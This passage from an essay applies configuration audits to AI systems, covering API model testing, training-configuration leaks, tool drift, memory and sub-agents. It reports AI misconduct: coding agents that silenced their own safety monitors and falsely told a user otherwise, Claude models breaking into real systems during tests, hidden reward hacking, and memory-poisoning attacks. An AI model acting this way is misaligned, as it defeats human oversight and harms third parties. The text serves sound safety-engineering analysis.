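An auditor can't predict from the model alone whether the scaffolding will matter. The insurer should therefore audit the model, prompt, tools and scaffolding together, as the system that makes the decisions.

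### Narrower checks after a change

The rule that one full audit is enough depends on engineers knowing which requirements a change could affect. Drawings show what a missile's radio is connected to, so engineers can see what replacing it might affect. Prompts have no such drawings. For example, a line in Claude Code's prompt that limited the length of its answers also made its code worse.

Scaffolding changes are hard to check too. Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, ran 35 successive releases of the coding agent Qwen Code with the same model. Success rates did not improve significantly, but later releases used nearly twice as many tokens. Every decline in quality that the researchers traced came from a change that had passed all of the project's automated checks. The study used only 50 tasks per release, so it could easily have missed changes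 of several percentage points in the success rate. Declines most often followed changes to the code that communicates with the model or manages its context, which suggests that engineers should test this code most thoroughly.

Repeating a test of an AI system costs less than firing another missile. The insurer could rerun its whole set of past claims after every change to the prompt, scaffolding or model settings, and limit only the human part of the audit. After a prompt edit, auditors would read a sample of the decisions that changed, but for a new model snapshot they would recheck every requirement.

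### The functional half of the fourth premise

An audit can confirm that the claims agent meets a stated requirement, within a stated margin of error, on claims like those in the test, but not that the agent will always follow its specification or that the specification covers everything that matters. The functional half of the argument's premise is therefore true only in a weaker form.

The weaker form would still help the investigator of the £8,400 payment. If the auditors had tested prompt 14 on slow leaks and it had passed, the payment might be one of the rare errors the insurer had agreed to tolerate. If no test included a slow leak, the specification or the tests had a gap.

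Traceability depends less on whether a system meets its requirements, which a functional configuration audit checks, than on whether the records describe the system that ran. If they don't, an investigator can't identify the configuration at all.

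## Physical configuration audit of AI systems

A physical configuration audit compares a finished item with the documents that describe it. In the claims case, it would establish whether the insurer's servers were running prompt 14 and release 3.2 on 14 September. Defence auditors also inspect the process that produced the item, which for a model is training.

### The procedure in defence

The Department of Defense has auditors examine a unit that represents the production design, normally one of the first produced, and check that the design documents match it. They also validate many of the processes the contractor uses to build it. The audit establishes the product baseline. Even if the government doesn't plan to control the detailed design, the contractor should do the audit internally, because it needs a known starting point for controlling later changes. Software normally goes into production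 in the form that passed the functional audit, so the physical and functional audits can take place together.

The Department of Defense advises another audit if a production line restarts after several years, or if a new contractor takes over an item that is complex or difficult to make. Moving an open-weight model to a new hosting company is similar, because the weights stay the same but the new host uses its own kernels, templates and default settings.

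Approved changes need checking too. If every future unit will get a change on the production line, it is normally enough to confirm that the manufacturing instructions include it and to inspect the first units. An AI operator that rebuilds all its servers from one packaged image is in this position. If technicians have to modify many units already in service, checking them all can take a long time, as it can for an AI operator whose engineers update servers one by one.

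After delivery, the aim is to keep an exact record of each unit through every repair and modification. According to the handbook, haste, unauthorised changes, overwork, carelessness, unfinished paperwork and cannibalisation (taking parts from one unit to repair another) sometimes compromise this aim. Technicians sometimes have to inspect a unit against the approved documents to find out what it contains before they can work on it. They then either change the unit to match the documents or correct the records.

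The insurer would face the same choice if it found an unapproved prompt on a server. Changing the records to match would be quicker, but it would make an unapproved change part of the official configuration. Restoring the approved prompt would be better, and whoever wanted the new wording could then propose it in the normal way.

### Checking a system from inside

An operator with access to its own servers can automate most of the comparison:

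1. The operator signs the manifest of each approved release.
2. When a server starts, a loading program verifies the signature and computes the digest of each file. It refuses to start the server if any digest differs from the manifest.
3. The server logs the manifest's digest, the time and an identifier for that start.
4. At intervals, a separate program compares the prompt and settings in use with the manifest, because somebody could have changed them since the server started.

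The cost is small. At one gigabyte a second, computing the digest of a 54 GB weights file takes less than a minute.

These checks depend on the server's own reports, so an intruder who controlled the server could load different weights and still log the approved digest. Hardware attestation makes this harder. The manufacturer puts a secret signing key inside the processor or a separate security chip. As the machine starts, the hardware records digests of the software it loads. It then signs those digests together with a random number that the checker has just sent, so that nobody can pass off an old report as new. The checker verifies the signature using the manufacturer's public certificates and compares the digests with the approved ones.

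Attestation covers only what the start-up process measures, and the weights usually load later, as data. To include them, the operator has to use a loading program that is itself measured and that adds the weights' digest to the report. The report describes the machine at the time of loading, so it would not show later changes in memory. Attestation also depends on the signing key staying secret, which is harder to guarantee against someone with physical access to the machine.

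A customer would also need to verify that a particular answer came from the attested server. During Anthropic's routing error in 2025, each server could have passed attestation while requests went to the wrong group of servers. The provider could solve this by having each server sign its answers with a key that exists only inside the attested environment. Even then, attestation would identify the software without showing that it worked correctly.

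A safeguard can also be inactive even when the files match the manifest. Anthropic uses classifiers, separate models that screen conversations, to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company first deployed models with these classifiers in May 2025, but they did not run on contractors' traffic until April 2026. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the traffic carried an "internal use" flag and came from roughly 50,000 people. Anthropic fixed the fault and found no evidence of misuse, according to the investment platform Webull, but acknowledged that similar gaps might exist elsewhere.

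An auditor who only looked for the classifiers on the servers could have found them in place. To catch this fault, the auditor would have had to send a test request through every route into the system, including the contractors', and confirm that the classifier ran each time.

### Testing a rented model from outside

A customer who rents a model can't compute the digest of its weights, but can compare its answers with those of a known version. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats this comparison as a two-sample test, a statistical method for judging whether two sets of data came from the same source. The customer collects answers to the same prompts from the API and from a trusted copy of the model, using the same sampling settings. The test then checks whether answers from the same set resemble each other more than answers from different sets.

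To measure resemblance, the researchers counted the positions at which two answers have the same token. Let *s*(*P*, *P*) be the average count for two answers from the trusted copy, *s*(*Q*, *Q*) the average for two from the API, and *s*(*P*, *Q*) the average for one of each, always comparing answers to the same prompt. The distance between the two sources is:

*D* = *s*(*P*, *P*) + *s*(*Q*, *Q*) − 2*s*(*P*, *Q*)

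If both sources run the same model, the three averages should be about equal and *D* should be close to zero. Suppose two trusted answers agree at 20 positions on average, two API answers at 24, and a mixed pair at 15. Then *D* is 20 + 24 − 2 × 15 = 14. To test whether chance could explain this value, a program can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and recalculate *D* each time. If very few shuffles give a value of at least 14, the API is probably serving something different.

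The simulations used 25 prompts that asked a model to continue a passage from Wikipedia, with an average of ten answers to each. At a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4 per cent for quantised and watermarked models. A watermarked model favours certain words so that its owner can later recognise its text. The test was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. It detected a light fine-tune more than half the time after only 42 training steps, even when the training data was code and the test prompts were ordinary prose.

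The researchers then tested 31 commercial endpoints that offered Meta's Llama 3 and 3.1 models in the summer of 2024. They accepted either 16-bit or 32-bit weights as genuine and flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both. The test flagged 11 endpoints, including all four of Perplexity's and three of Amazon Bedrock's four. Each audit cost less than a dollar. One Perplexity endpoint, for Llama 3 8B, was about as far from Meta's published weights as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. None of Together AI's endpoints was flagged. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI and that nobody there saw the results before publication.

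These results are more than two years old and don't indicate how the same companies serve models now. A flag also doesn't show that a provider has substituted a cheaper model, because quantisation, a different template or a mistake in the sampling code could also cause a flag. The distance was only moderately correlated with differences in accuracy on a coding test, so a flagged endpoint may work almost as well as the original.

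Later methods get more information from each answer. The rank-based uniformity test (Zhu and colleagues, 2025; described in *DiFR*, 2025) takes one answer per prompt from the API and typically 100 from a reference copy that the tester runs. It then ranks the API's answer against the reference answers, using the reference model's probabilities. Across prompts, these ranks should be spread evenly if the two models are the same, so bunching at one end shows that the models differ.

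Both tests compare distributions of answers, so neither can be used to check a single answer. *DiFR* contrasts them with checks in which the tester and the provider share a sampling seed. With the same seed and sampling method, a reference copy of the model should choose the same token at nearly every position, with exceptions due to small numerical differences. Every token then provides evidence, but the provider has to cooperate and the tester needs the weights.

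Cryptographic proofs would be stronger still, because the provider would have to prove that it ran the right model for each answer. Gao and colleagues considered the methods of the time too slow for large language models. One 2022 system took 41 minutes to produce a proof for a single prediction from a small image model.

The insurer has no trusted copy of its model, because the provider doesn't release the weights. When its board approved the snapshot "Alder-2026-05-12", the insurer could have saved ten of the model's written assessments of each of 25 test claims as a reference. A later test would show whether the model's answers had changed since approval, but not whether the provider was serving the right model at approval. A weekly test with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent would produce a false alarm about once every two years.

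Faults that affect few requests, as Anthropic's routing error did at first, would often escape such a test. A dishonest provider might also recognise the test prompts and send only those to the genuine model. The insurer could make this harder by mixing the test claims with real ones.

### Training as a production process

The other half of a physical audit checks production, and it applies to the company that trains the model. Much of that training is now reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, a program called the reward code scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A training configuration therefore includes the tasks, the reward code, and the exact information that code receives.

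That last item matters because modern models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) calls the ability to monitor models a core pillar of the company's safety cases and says OpenAI has so far relied partly on written reasoning for that monitoring. If the reward code can read the reasoning, training may teach the model to write whatever scores well. A model that had planned to cheat might keep cheating but stop writing down the plan.

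In 2026 three developers disclosed accidental exposures of this kind. In its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that a technical error had let reward code see the model's reasoning in about 8 per cent of reinforcement learning episodes. The affected tasks all involved operating graphical interfaces, office work or a small set of scientific and technical problems. The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic did not know whether the error had significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasoned.

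Anthropic published new estimates that August. In its *Risk Report* (2026), quoted by Mowshowitz, the company wrote that it had found more such leaks after believing it had removed almost all of them. It put the share for Mythos Preview at 5.1 per cent, counting only exposed episodes used for training, and gave figures for four other releases. All these figures are lower bounds. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic now believes the exposure substantially damaged its ability to monitor Mythos Preview's reasoning, based on a test in which a model tries to complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing.

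In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that language models grading some of its training episodes had been able to read the reasoning of the models being trained. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, saw a draft of the disclosure and published an assessment, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. According to the review, the affected grader scored 1.5 per cent of episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and OpenAI found the exposure by running a new detection program on past training runs.

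OpenAI concluded that the exposure was unlikely to have had substantial effects. Access to the reasoning made no easily measured difference to the grades, and a standard measure of how well people can monitor the models stayed fairly constant. That measure also did not change when OpenAI repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant, but OpenAI did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed, and estimated that this evidence removed 80 per cent of the extra concern the news had caused. But a rare effect could have escaped both checks. For example, if the model had mentioned a desire for power in 0.1 per cent of the affected episodes, and the grader had marked down only those episodes, the model could have learned to stop mentioning it while the overall measure stayed the same. The reviewer estimated a chance of about 3 per cent that training had suppressed warnings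 of this kind.

The clearest evidence of harm comes from Google. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Signs of reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended, increased by 26 per cent during the run, while words associated with it became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning. The share of hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2 per cent to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run where the penalty did not apply to the reasoning, that share stayed about the same. The run was small, and no production model came from it.

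### What an audit of the training configuration would have caught

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that Anthropic should have caught its error much sooner. In Redwood's view, Anthropic should have reworked its process when it found an earlier, separate leak that affected less than 0.01 per cent of episodes in the training of Opus 4.6. Redwood guesses that many groups were building training tasks in parallel and that nobody was responsible for checking every task for this mistake.

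Redwood suggests that someone could have read 100 random samples of the exact input to the reward code. If a share *r* of episodes is exposed, the chance of finding at least one in *n* random samples is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ, as with rare failures in a functional audit. The table applies this formula to Anthropic's figures and to the 0.1 per cent target that Webull reports for the company's new controls.

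| Case | Share of episodes exposed | Chance that 100 samples include one | Samples for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first estimate | 8% | Over 99.9% | 36 |
| Mythos Preview, August estimate | 5.1% | 99.5% | 58 |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 2.7% | 94% | 110 |
| Opus 4.7 | 1.4% | 76% | 213 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.27% | 24% | About 1,110 |
| Opus 4.6, August estimate | 0.2% | 18% | About 1,500 |
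| Target for new controls | 0.1% | 10% | About 3,000 |
| Opus 4.6, earlier leak | Under 0.01% | Under 1% | About 30,000 or more |

Redwood was therefore right about the 8 per cent case, but a random sample of 100 would probably have missed the smaller leaks. Sampling by task would work better, because exposure usually comes from a fault in the code of a particular training task. An auditor who read a few episodes from every task could find a leak even in a task that was seldom used in training.

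Redwood Research also proposes a test that needs no human reader. A program takes a finished episode, changes only the reasoning and recalculates the reward. If the reward changes by more than its usual random variation, the reward code must have access to the reasoning. Redwood estimates that a process to catch most faulty tasks before training would have taken a couple of person-weeks to set up. OpenAI's scan of its past runs suggests that automatic detection is practical, although OpenAI ran the scan after the affected models had finished training.

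Anthropic checked its training tasks beforehand for opportunities to hack the reward and for mismatches between the instructions and the scoring. It fixed numerous problems but knew it had missed some. A separate check looked for tasks that might encourage a model to seek power. These checks are closer to a functional audit, because they examine what a task would teach. A physical audit would have listed the fields that the reward code received and checked them against a written rule that they must not include reasoning.

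Such a rule must exist before anyone can audit against it. Claude Opus 4 also had its reasoning exposed, which Redwood Research attributes to unclear priorities at Anthropic about avoiding it. An auditor of that model would have had no requirement to check the reward code against.

Other training errors would be easier to find by inspection. To teach the model behind Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to report what it had done, Anthropic trained it on conversations in which somebody had already written bad behaviour into the model's turns. But a bug gave all of the model's turns a weight of 1, so training also taught it to behave badly. According to the passage that Mowshowitz quotes, the model became about twice as likely as Mythos Preview had been at a similar stage to continue bad behaviour that someone had started for it. Anthropic fixed the bug and restarted training from before that point. Comparing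 the weights in the data file with the dataset's specification would have revealed the mistake before any training.

Redwood does not take these errors as typical of Anthropic's safety work, because Anthropic's case for the safety of its models doesn't depend much on reading their reasoning. Redwood also warns against focusing too much on this one fault, since models may learn to hide their reasoning in other ways, such as from training on earlier models' outputs. OpenAI found that reinforcement learning and model-generated data can both increase a model's control over what it writes in its reasoning. A training run could therefore pass a physical audit and still produce a model that is hard to monitor.

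### Test environments connected to the internet

A developer's test environments can also differ from their descriptions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests. In each test, the model had to retrieve a secret from a target machine in a fictional scenario. The prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The same outside company built all four tests.

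In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. The runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours.

A physical audit would have needed only one test, in which a program inside the environment tried to reach an outside website before each run and cancelled the run if it succeeded. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended. It has since set requirements for outside partners to meet before they run unreleased models without cybersecurity safeguards.

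Isolation would not have corrected the models' behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to an operational security failure, and partly to the models' biased reasoning and willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a task. The UK AI Security Institute reported a further incident in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during a test. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so comparing the system with its documents would have found no discrepancy.

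Anthropic's search for affected runs also shows why an audit needs complete records. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought a model might have had internet access, and found three incidents. In August, while preparing transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, it noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other case as serious. If each environment had logged its network settings at the start of a run, a simple query would have found the connected ones.

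### The physical half of the fourth premise

The premise requires that audits can confirm a system matches its records, and they can for the parts the insurer hosts. Checks at loading and at intervals afterwards would catch a wrong prompt or an old release on any of its servers, and attestation would make the results hard to fake. The insurer would also have to test that each safeguard actually runs, as the contractors' unfiltered traffic at Anthropic showed.

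At present, customers mostly can't perform a physical configuration audit of a model they rent. Tests through the API can detect some changes since approval, but they can't confirm which weights or software produced a given answer. Providers could supply that confirmation by signing each answer on an attested server, which would let customers verify the model's identity without seeing its weights.

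Customers have even less access to the training process, so they depend on what developers disclose and on outside reviewers. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is one such review, carried out for METR. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's written report, so in configuration management terms they reviewed the documents without inspecting the product. Anthropic could veto publication, although it made no redactions. METR's separate agreement to investigate the cybersecurity incidents is closer to a physical audit, because Anthropic has given METR wide access to transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information.

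In the claims case, a physical audit would give the investigator good evidence about the prompt and scaffolding. If the loading logs showed that every server started with the approved release, and later checks found no change, the investigator could rule out an unauthorised prompt as the cause of the £8,400 payment. If the model's answers in September still matched the saved test assessments, a large change in the model would also be unlikely.

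## Parts of an agent that change after approval

A check at loading works well for the claims agent's prompt and scaffolding, because those files change only when somebody installs new ones. But the agent's memory changes with each claim, and outside firms can alter the damage estimator and the fraud check at any time. Some agents also write instructions to use later, or start other agents to help with a task.

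The engineers who developed configuration management could usually make four assumptions about a product:

- It has a finite list of items, which they can draw up before release.
- It stays in a stable state between releases.
- Changes are discrete, so a board can consider each one and a record can describe it.
- Each change has an identified human author, who can explain it and answer for it.

Hardware never fully met these assumptions. Two aircraft of the same model diverge in service as technicians repair and modify them, so engineers keep a separate record for each serial number. Configuration management can therefore still apply to an agent that breaks an assumption, provided that some existing technique works for the part that breaks it.

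### How combinations grow

Suppose an agent uses five outside tools, and each could be running any of three versions. If the operator also has four prompts and two models in use, the number of possible configurations is:

3⁵ × 4 × 2 = 1,944

A sixth tool would raise the number of configurations from 1,944 to 5,832. Auditing every configuration would be impractical. To certify one requirement for one configuration, the insurer's auditors would need to run 600 excluded claims without a failure, so certifying it for all 1,944 would take more than a million trials.

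Tracing an action is much easier because each run uses only one configuration. Seven version identifiers (five for the tools, one for the prompt and one for the model) distinguish that configuration from the other 1,943.

An operator can also reduce the number of configurations it has to test by approving a few combinations and refusing to run the rest. If suppliers control some of the versions, it can use a method from conventional software testing, which is to choose a set of combinations in which every pair of versions appears together at least once. Fewer than 50 combinations would be enough here. But this method can miss faults that occur only when three parts interact, such as the bug in how Claude Code cleared old reasoning.

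Counting configurations assumes that each part has distinct versions. An agent's memory can contain almost any text, so the number of configurations that include memory has no useful limit.

### Outside tools

Many agents use external tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data. The application requests a server's list of tools, receives a schema for each, and adds the schemas to the model's input as guidance.

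The Model Context Protocol's developer page *Subscriptions* states that a server's catalogue "is not fixed" and that tools can appear while the system is running. A user typically approves a server once. According to *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026), the server can later return different tool definitions, and the protocol does not require the application to ask for approval again. An outside firm can therefore change what the model reads between the operator's releases, so the operator cannot assume that the agent stays the same.

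Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, measured how often such changes occur in the official MCP registry, a public list of servers. Over 89 days from the end of April, the registry grew from 3,510 servers to 18,966. On a typical day, 1.47 per cent of entries changed. If every change affected a different server, the share that had changed after 30 days would be:

1 − (1 − 0.01465)³⁰ ≈ 36%

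The actual share was about a third of that, because the same servers changed repeatedly. The most active 5 per cent of servers accounted for 61 per cent of the changes, and about three-quarters never changed.

| Time since approval | Entries changed, predicted from the daily rate | Entries changed, measured | Descriptions changed, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 35.8% | 11.9% | 3.3% |
| 60 days | 58.7% | 16.3% | 5.5% |
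| 89 days | 73.1% | 19.1% | 6.9% |

When Bharti simulated rechecking only the 5 per cent of servers that had changed most often, this caught only about a fifth of the later description changes among servers already in the catalogue. Few servers had any history of such changes to rank them by, and about half of all description changes were on servers that had only just joined. Bharti recommends storing a digest of each description, reviewing a server again as soon as its digest changes, and periodically checking the whole catalogue.

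The registry's descriptions are short summaries, and the study did not observe the tools themselves. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined the tools in the published versions of 515 servers. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5 per cent of the original tools and withdrawn another 22.1 per cent. These figures cover each server's whole release history, so they don't conflict with the lower rates in the registry.

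Liu and colleagues also tested how well agents cope with tool changes. They had a language model alter the tools on 123 servers in ways that resembled real updates, then gave agents the same tasks as before. Task performance fell by 13.7 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 14.4 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Adding or modifying tools caused most of the drop, while removing redundant ones made little difference. Newer models may adapt better, but an operator can't assume that a correct tool update will leave its agent's behaviour unchanged.

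Version pinning (installing a fixed version and keeping it) solves much of this problem when the operator can run the tool locally. It works less well if the installed program gets its answers from a remote service. *ProbeID* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers repeated the same calls to a set of tools for 77 days. One tool's divergence from its original behaviour rose from 0.10 after a day to the maximum of 1.00 after 55 days, although its pinned version never changed. A change on the researchers' own machine made another tool appear to change at 69 days.

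Interface control, under which neither builder changes an agreed connection alone, is the other classical technique for parts from different suppliers. MCP is such an agreement, and suppliers can be slow to follow when it changes. In July 2026 its latest revision removed the exchange of messages that used to open each connection, which broke compatibility with older software. In *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 1,000 randomly chosen servers three months after the change and again after four. Among the servers that revealed which version they supported, the share that showed only the old one fell from 79.7 to 72.9 per cent. Of the 27 servers that added the new version between the tests, 16 were under a single domain, so one operator's decision can change many tools at once.

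The revision makes changes somewhat easier to track. Model Context Protocol (2026) requires each tool list to include a hint about how long the application can reuse it. Applications can also receive notices of changes, but only if they subscribe. In its announcement, Model Context Protocol (2026), the project also promises at least twelve months' warning before it removes a protocol feature, but the firms that run servers can still withdraw their own tools at any time. A server may also offer different tools to applications with different capabilities, so an operator needs to save the list that its own agent received.

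The insurer could apply supplier control by having its scaffolding compute a digest of each outside tool's description before every claim. If the digest differed from the approved one, the agent would pass the claim to a person. This check would miss a change in how the damage estimator processes photographs if the tool's description stayed the same. To detect such a change, the insurer would need the weekly test with fixed photographs or a contract requiring the supplier to announce changes.

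### Hosted models behind an alias

Customers who call a model through an alias can't assume that changes arrive as discrete events, because the provider can put a new model behind the same name without giving them a change to review. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reports that the alias "deepseek-chat" has been available since May 2024, while DeepSeek has moved it through several versions of its model.

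Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine offered dated or versioned names, but only five documented a name that customers could pin to one snapshot. Only two published a central list showing which snapshot each alias currently pointed to. A customer of the other seven who recorded only an alias would struggle to work out later which model had answered.

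Using a snapshot, as the insurer does, prevents the provider from moving the name to a new model, but the snapshot may not last as long as the system that depends on it. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) reports a September 2025 test in which four models decided whether to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in name and university. A year later, the providers had retired two of the models and withdrawn a third from the service Facchini was using.

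The fourth model was still available under the same name, but its behavior had changed. In 2025 it invested more in founders from elite universities, and a year later this premium was about four-fifths of its original size. The retired models' successors showed the same bias, also in different amounts. The size of a bias reported in an old audit could therefore be wrong even if its direction was still correct.

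Facchini distinguishes product drift, where a provider replaces or removes the model behind a name, from version drift, where it changes how it serves the same model. Pinning addresses only replacement. Anthropic promises in its documentation, quoted in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), not to update "the weights or configuration of an existing model ID". But when the study repeated its measurements on a Claude 4.6 model under a fixed name, one component of the model's bias had halved while a related one had not changed. The study concludes that "pinned weights are not pinned behavior", because customers have no setting that fixes the serving software. It recommends dating each measurement and keeping some reference answers for comparison.

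Providers seem to differ considerably in how often they make such changes. Chauvin and colleagues detected none on the 19 OpenAI endpoints they monitored, but about 2.2 a year per endpoint at Fireworks, which hosts other companies' models.

*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes that customers treat a model update like a new version of a software library and block it if it fails their own tests. This works if the old snapshot remains available during the tests. With an alias, the new model may already be making decisions before the customer notices the change.

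A customer using snapshots still has to finish testing a new one before the provider retires the old one. The notice periods in Facchini's study ranged from zero to six months, and providers missed them in both cases that could be checked. If the insurer needs ten weeks to audit a new snapshot and introduce it in stages, it should negotiate at least that much notice in its contract. It could also keep a second provider's model tested and approved as a backup.

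### Memory and retrieved text

Memory changes too often for anyone to treat each change as a release. Suppose the claims agent handles 200 claims a day and writes a note after one in ten. It would change its memory about 7,300 times a year, more than a board could review.

Most of these notes would be harmless facts, such as the name of a customer's plumber. But a note reading "leaks under kitchen sinks usually count as burst pipes" would act as an instruction. The model receives the notes and the system prompt together as text, and has no reliable way to tell that the insurer approved only the system prompt. Retrieved documents can have the same effect for a single task, or for longer if the agent saves something from them.

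*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes how a malicious document found in a routine web search can corrupt an agent's memory and influence an unrelated session weeks later, without either session looking unusual. In one experiment cited in the survey, attackers who could only send queries to an agent planted false memories 98.2 per cent of the time. The survey covers 116 papers up to April 2026. None of the benchmarks in it tests for attacks that build up over several sessions, so an agent could do well on all of them and still be vulnerable to such attacks.

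The records that engineers keep for individual aircraft are the best precedent for controlling an agent's memory. The insurer would approve the initial contents and then log every addition and deletion, recording the time of each change, the claim that prompted it and the text it was based on. Engineers could reconstruct the memory as it stood at any moment by starting with the approved contents and applying the logged changes in order. Storing the log would cost almost nothing because text takes up little space.

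The comparison with aircraft is imperfect because a technician who modifies an aircraft normally follows approved instructions, while the agent decides for itself what to write in its memory. The insurer can narrow this difference by approving rules for the memory in advance. For example, the rules could allow notes to contain facts about one customer but no general advice about exclusions, and could require notes to expire after 90 days. A program could enforce the expiry date exactly, but any automatic filter for separating facts from advice would make mistakes.

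The insurer should therefore also test the effect of the memory as a whole. Each month, it could run the same 1,000 past claims once with the approved initial memory and once with the current one. If the number of differing decisions exceeded the tolerance, engineers would restore an earlier copy and look for the notes that caused the change. Someone would then have to accept or reject the accumulated notes every month.

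### Skills that an agent writes

A skill is a reusable package of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads when a task needs it. Because skills are usually files outside the model, an agent with permission to write files can create or revise them.

*Harnessing Agent Skills* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a stored skill from its use in a particular run and from the resulting behaviour. For instance, a log may show that Claude read the instructions in Anthropic's skill for handling PDF files, but this doesn't prove that it followed them. An inventory of installed skills is even less informative, since the run may not have used many of them. The paper proposes recording which skills and versions each run used.

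A record of an agent's configuration should include its permissions, which can expire at a different time from its instructions. In an example from Claude Code's documentation, a skill for saving code changes gets advance approval to run three commands. The approval lasts for one turn, but the skill's instructions can remain in the model's input afterwards.

When an agent revises its skills from experience, the changes have no human author. Xia and colleagues reviewed 36 systems in practical use and 51 academic papers, and found that methods for accepting such revisions vary widely. A system called Aeon submits some changes for people to review before they take effect. By default, Trace2Skill merges lessons from past runs without using tests to choose among them. SkillClaw combines evidence from many sessions and shares the updated skills, so a mistake learned from one user's task could affect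 other users' tasks.

The researchers then compared eight systems with a four-layer reference design. Of the 15 functions that were incomplete or that they could not confirm, 14 were in the layer that records evidence and uses it to revise skills. Only one was in the layers that supply, select and run skills, so the systems were better at using skills than at showing where a revised skill had come from.

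Ordinary code review suits skills that an agent writes or revises, because a skill is a file that people can read, version and restore. The agent would save its draft in a separate area, and the scaffolding would load only skills with a recorded approval. If the claims agent drafted a skill for reading plumbers' reports, an engineer and the claims manager could review it as they would a change to the prompt, then decide whether to use it.

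An agent that improves its skills every day could soon produce more revisions than people can read carefully. Xia and colleagues note that strict validation slows useful updates, while weak validation lets skills drift. An operator could let revisions take effect automatically if they pass fixed tests and don't add permissions, and have people review the rest.

### Sub-agents created during a task

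A sub-agent is an agent that another agent starts to do part of its work. It has its own instructions and tools, and may run for only a few minutes. Nobody can list it before release, and it may no longer exist by the next audit, so configuration management can't assume that an agent has a finite list of parts.

The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI had seen several cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off. Zorz's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) adds that OpenAI was still monitoring the original agents in these cases, but not what they had launched.

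Because the number of sub-agents may have no limit, an operator could approve a small set of templates rather than each sub-agent. Each template would fix the model, tools, permissions and monitoring, and the scaffolding would start only sub-agents that match a template. As with manufactured units built to an approved design, each sub-agent would get a serial number. The scaffolding would save that number with the parent's identifier and the instructions the parent wrote.

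But the parent agent's instructions are free text, and they may influence the sub-agent more than anything in the template. Chu warns that one compromised sub-agent can spread harmful instructions to others that trust it. An instruction can also weaken as agents pass it on, even without an attacker.

### Agents as authors of changes

In October 2026 OpenAI reported two cases in which its coding agents, while doing routine engineering work inside the company, weakened the systems that monitor them. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), each agent considered whether to keep the safeguards, then interpreted ordinary instructions as permission to weaken them.

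In the first case, on 3 October, a researcher had told an agent not to send messages while it searched the company's chat system. The agent later applied this instruction to automatic safety alerts. Its sub-agent at first warned against silencing them, as Zorz reports, but did so when the agent ordered it to. The monitor kept recording its findings, but nobody received the alerts.

In the second case, which OpenAI discovered three days later, a user asked an agent to move a program to a new arrangement based on existing code. Another agent had already told this agent never to disable the monitor. When the agent passed the work to a sub-agent, it described the monitoring requirement more loosely, and the agent and the sub-agent then took the looser wording as permission to remove the monitor. When the user later asked whether the monitor was gone, the agent falsely said it had not removed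 it.

It is hard to attribute either change to a single party. The user gave the instruction that started the work, the parent agent interpreted it, and the sub-agent changed the software. OpenAI had trained the models and given them the access they needed.

Neither user had asked for weaker monitoring, and one got a false answer to a direct question about it. Naming that user as the author would make the record less accurate and would not help anyone prevent a repetition. The argument for treating users as authors is that an agent is a tool and people are responsible for what they do with tools. It would also keep a human name in every record.

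Classical change control avoids much of the difficulty by recording who proposed a change, who approved it and who installed it, rather than a single author. In OpenAI's first case, the parent agent proposed the change, the sub-agent installed it, and no one approved it. The change was unauthorised no matter which agent or person is considered its author, as was the 2025 edit to Grok's prompt.

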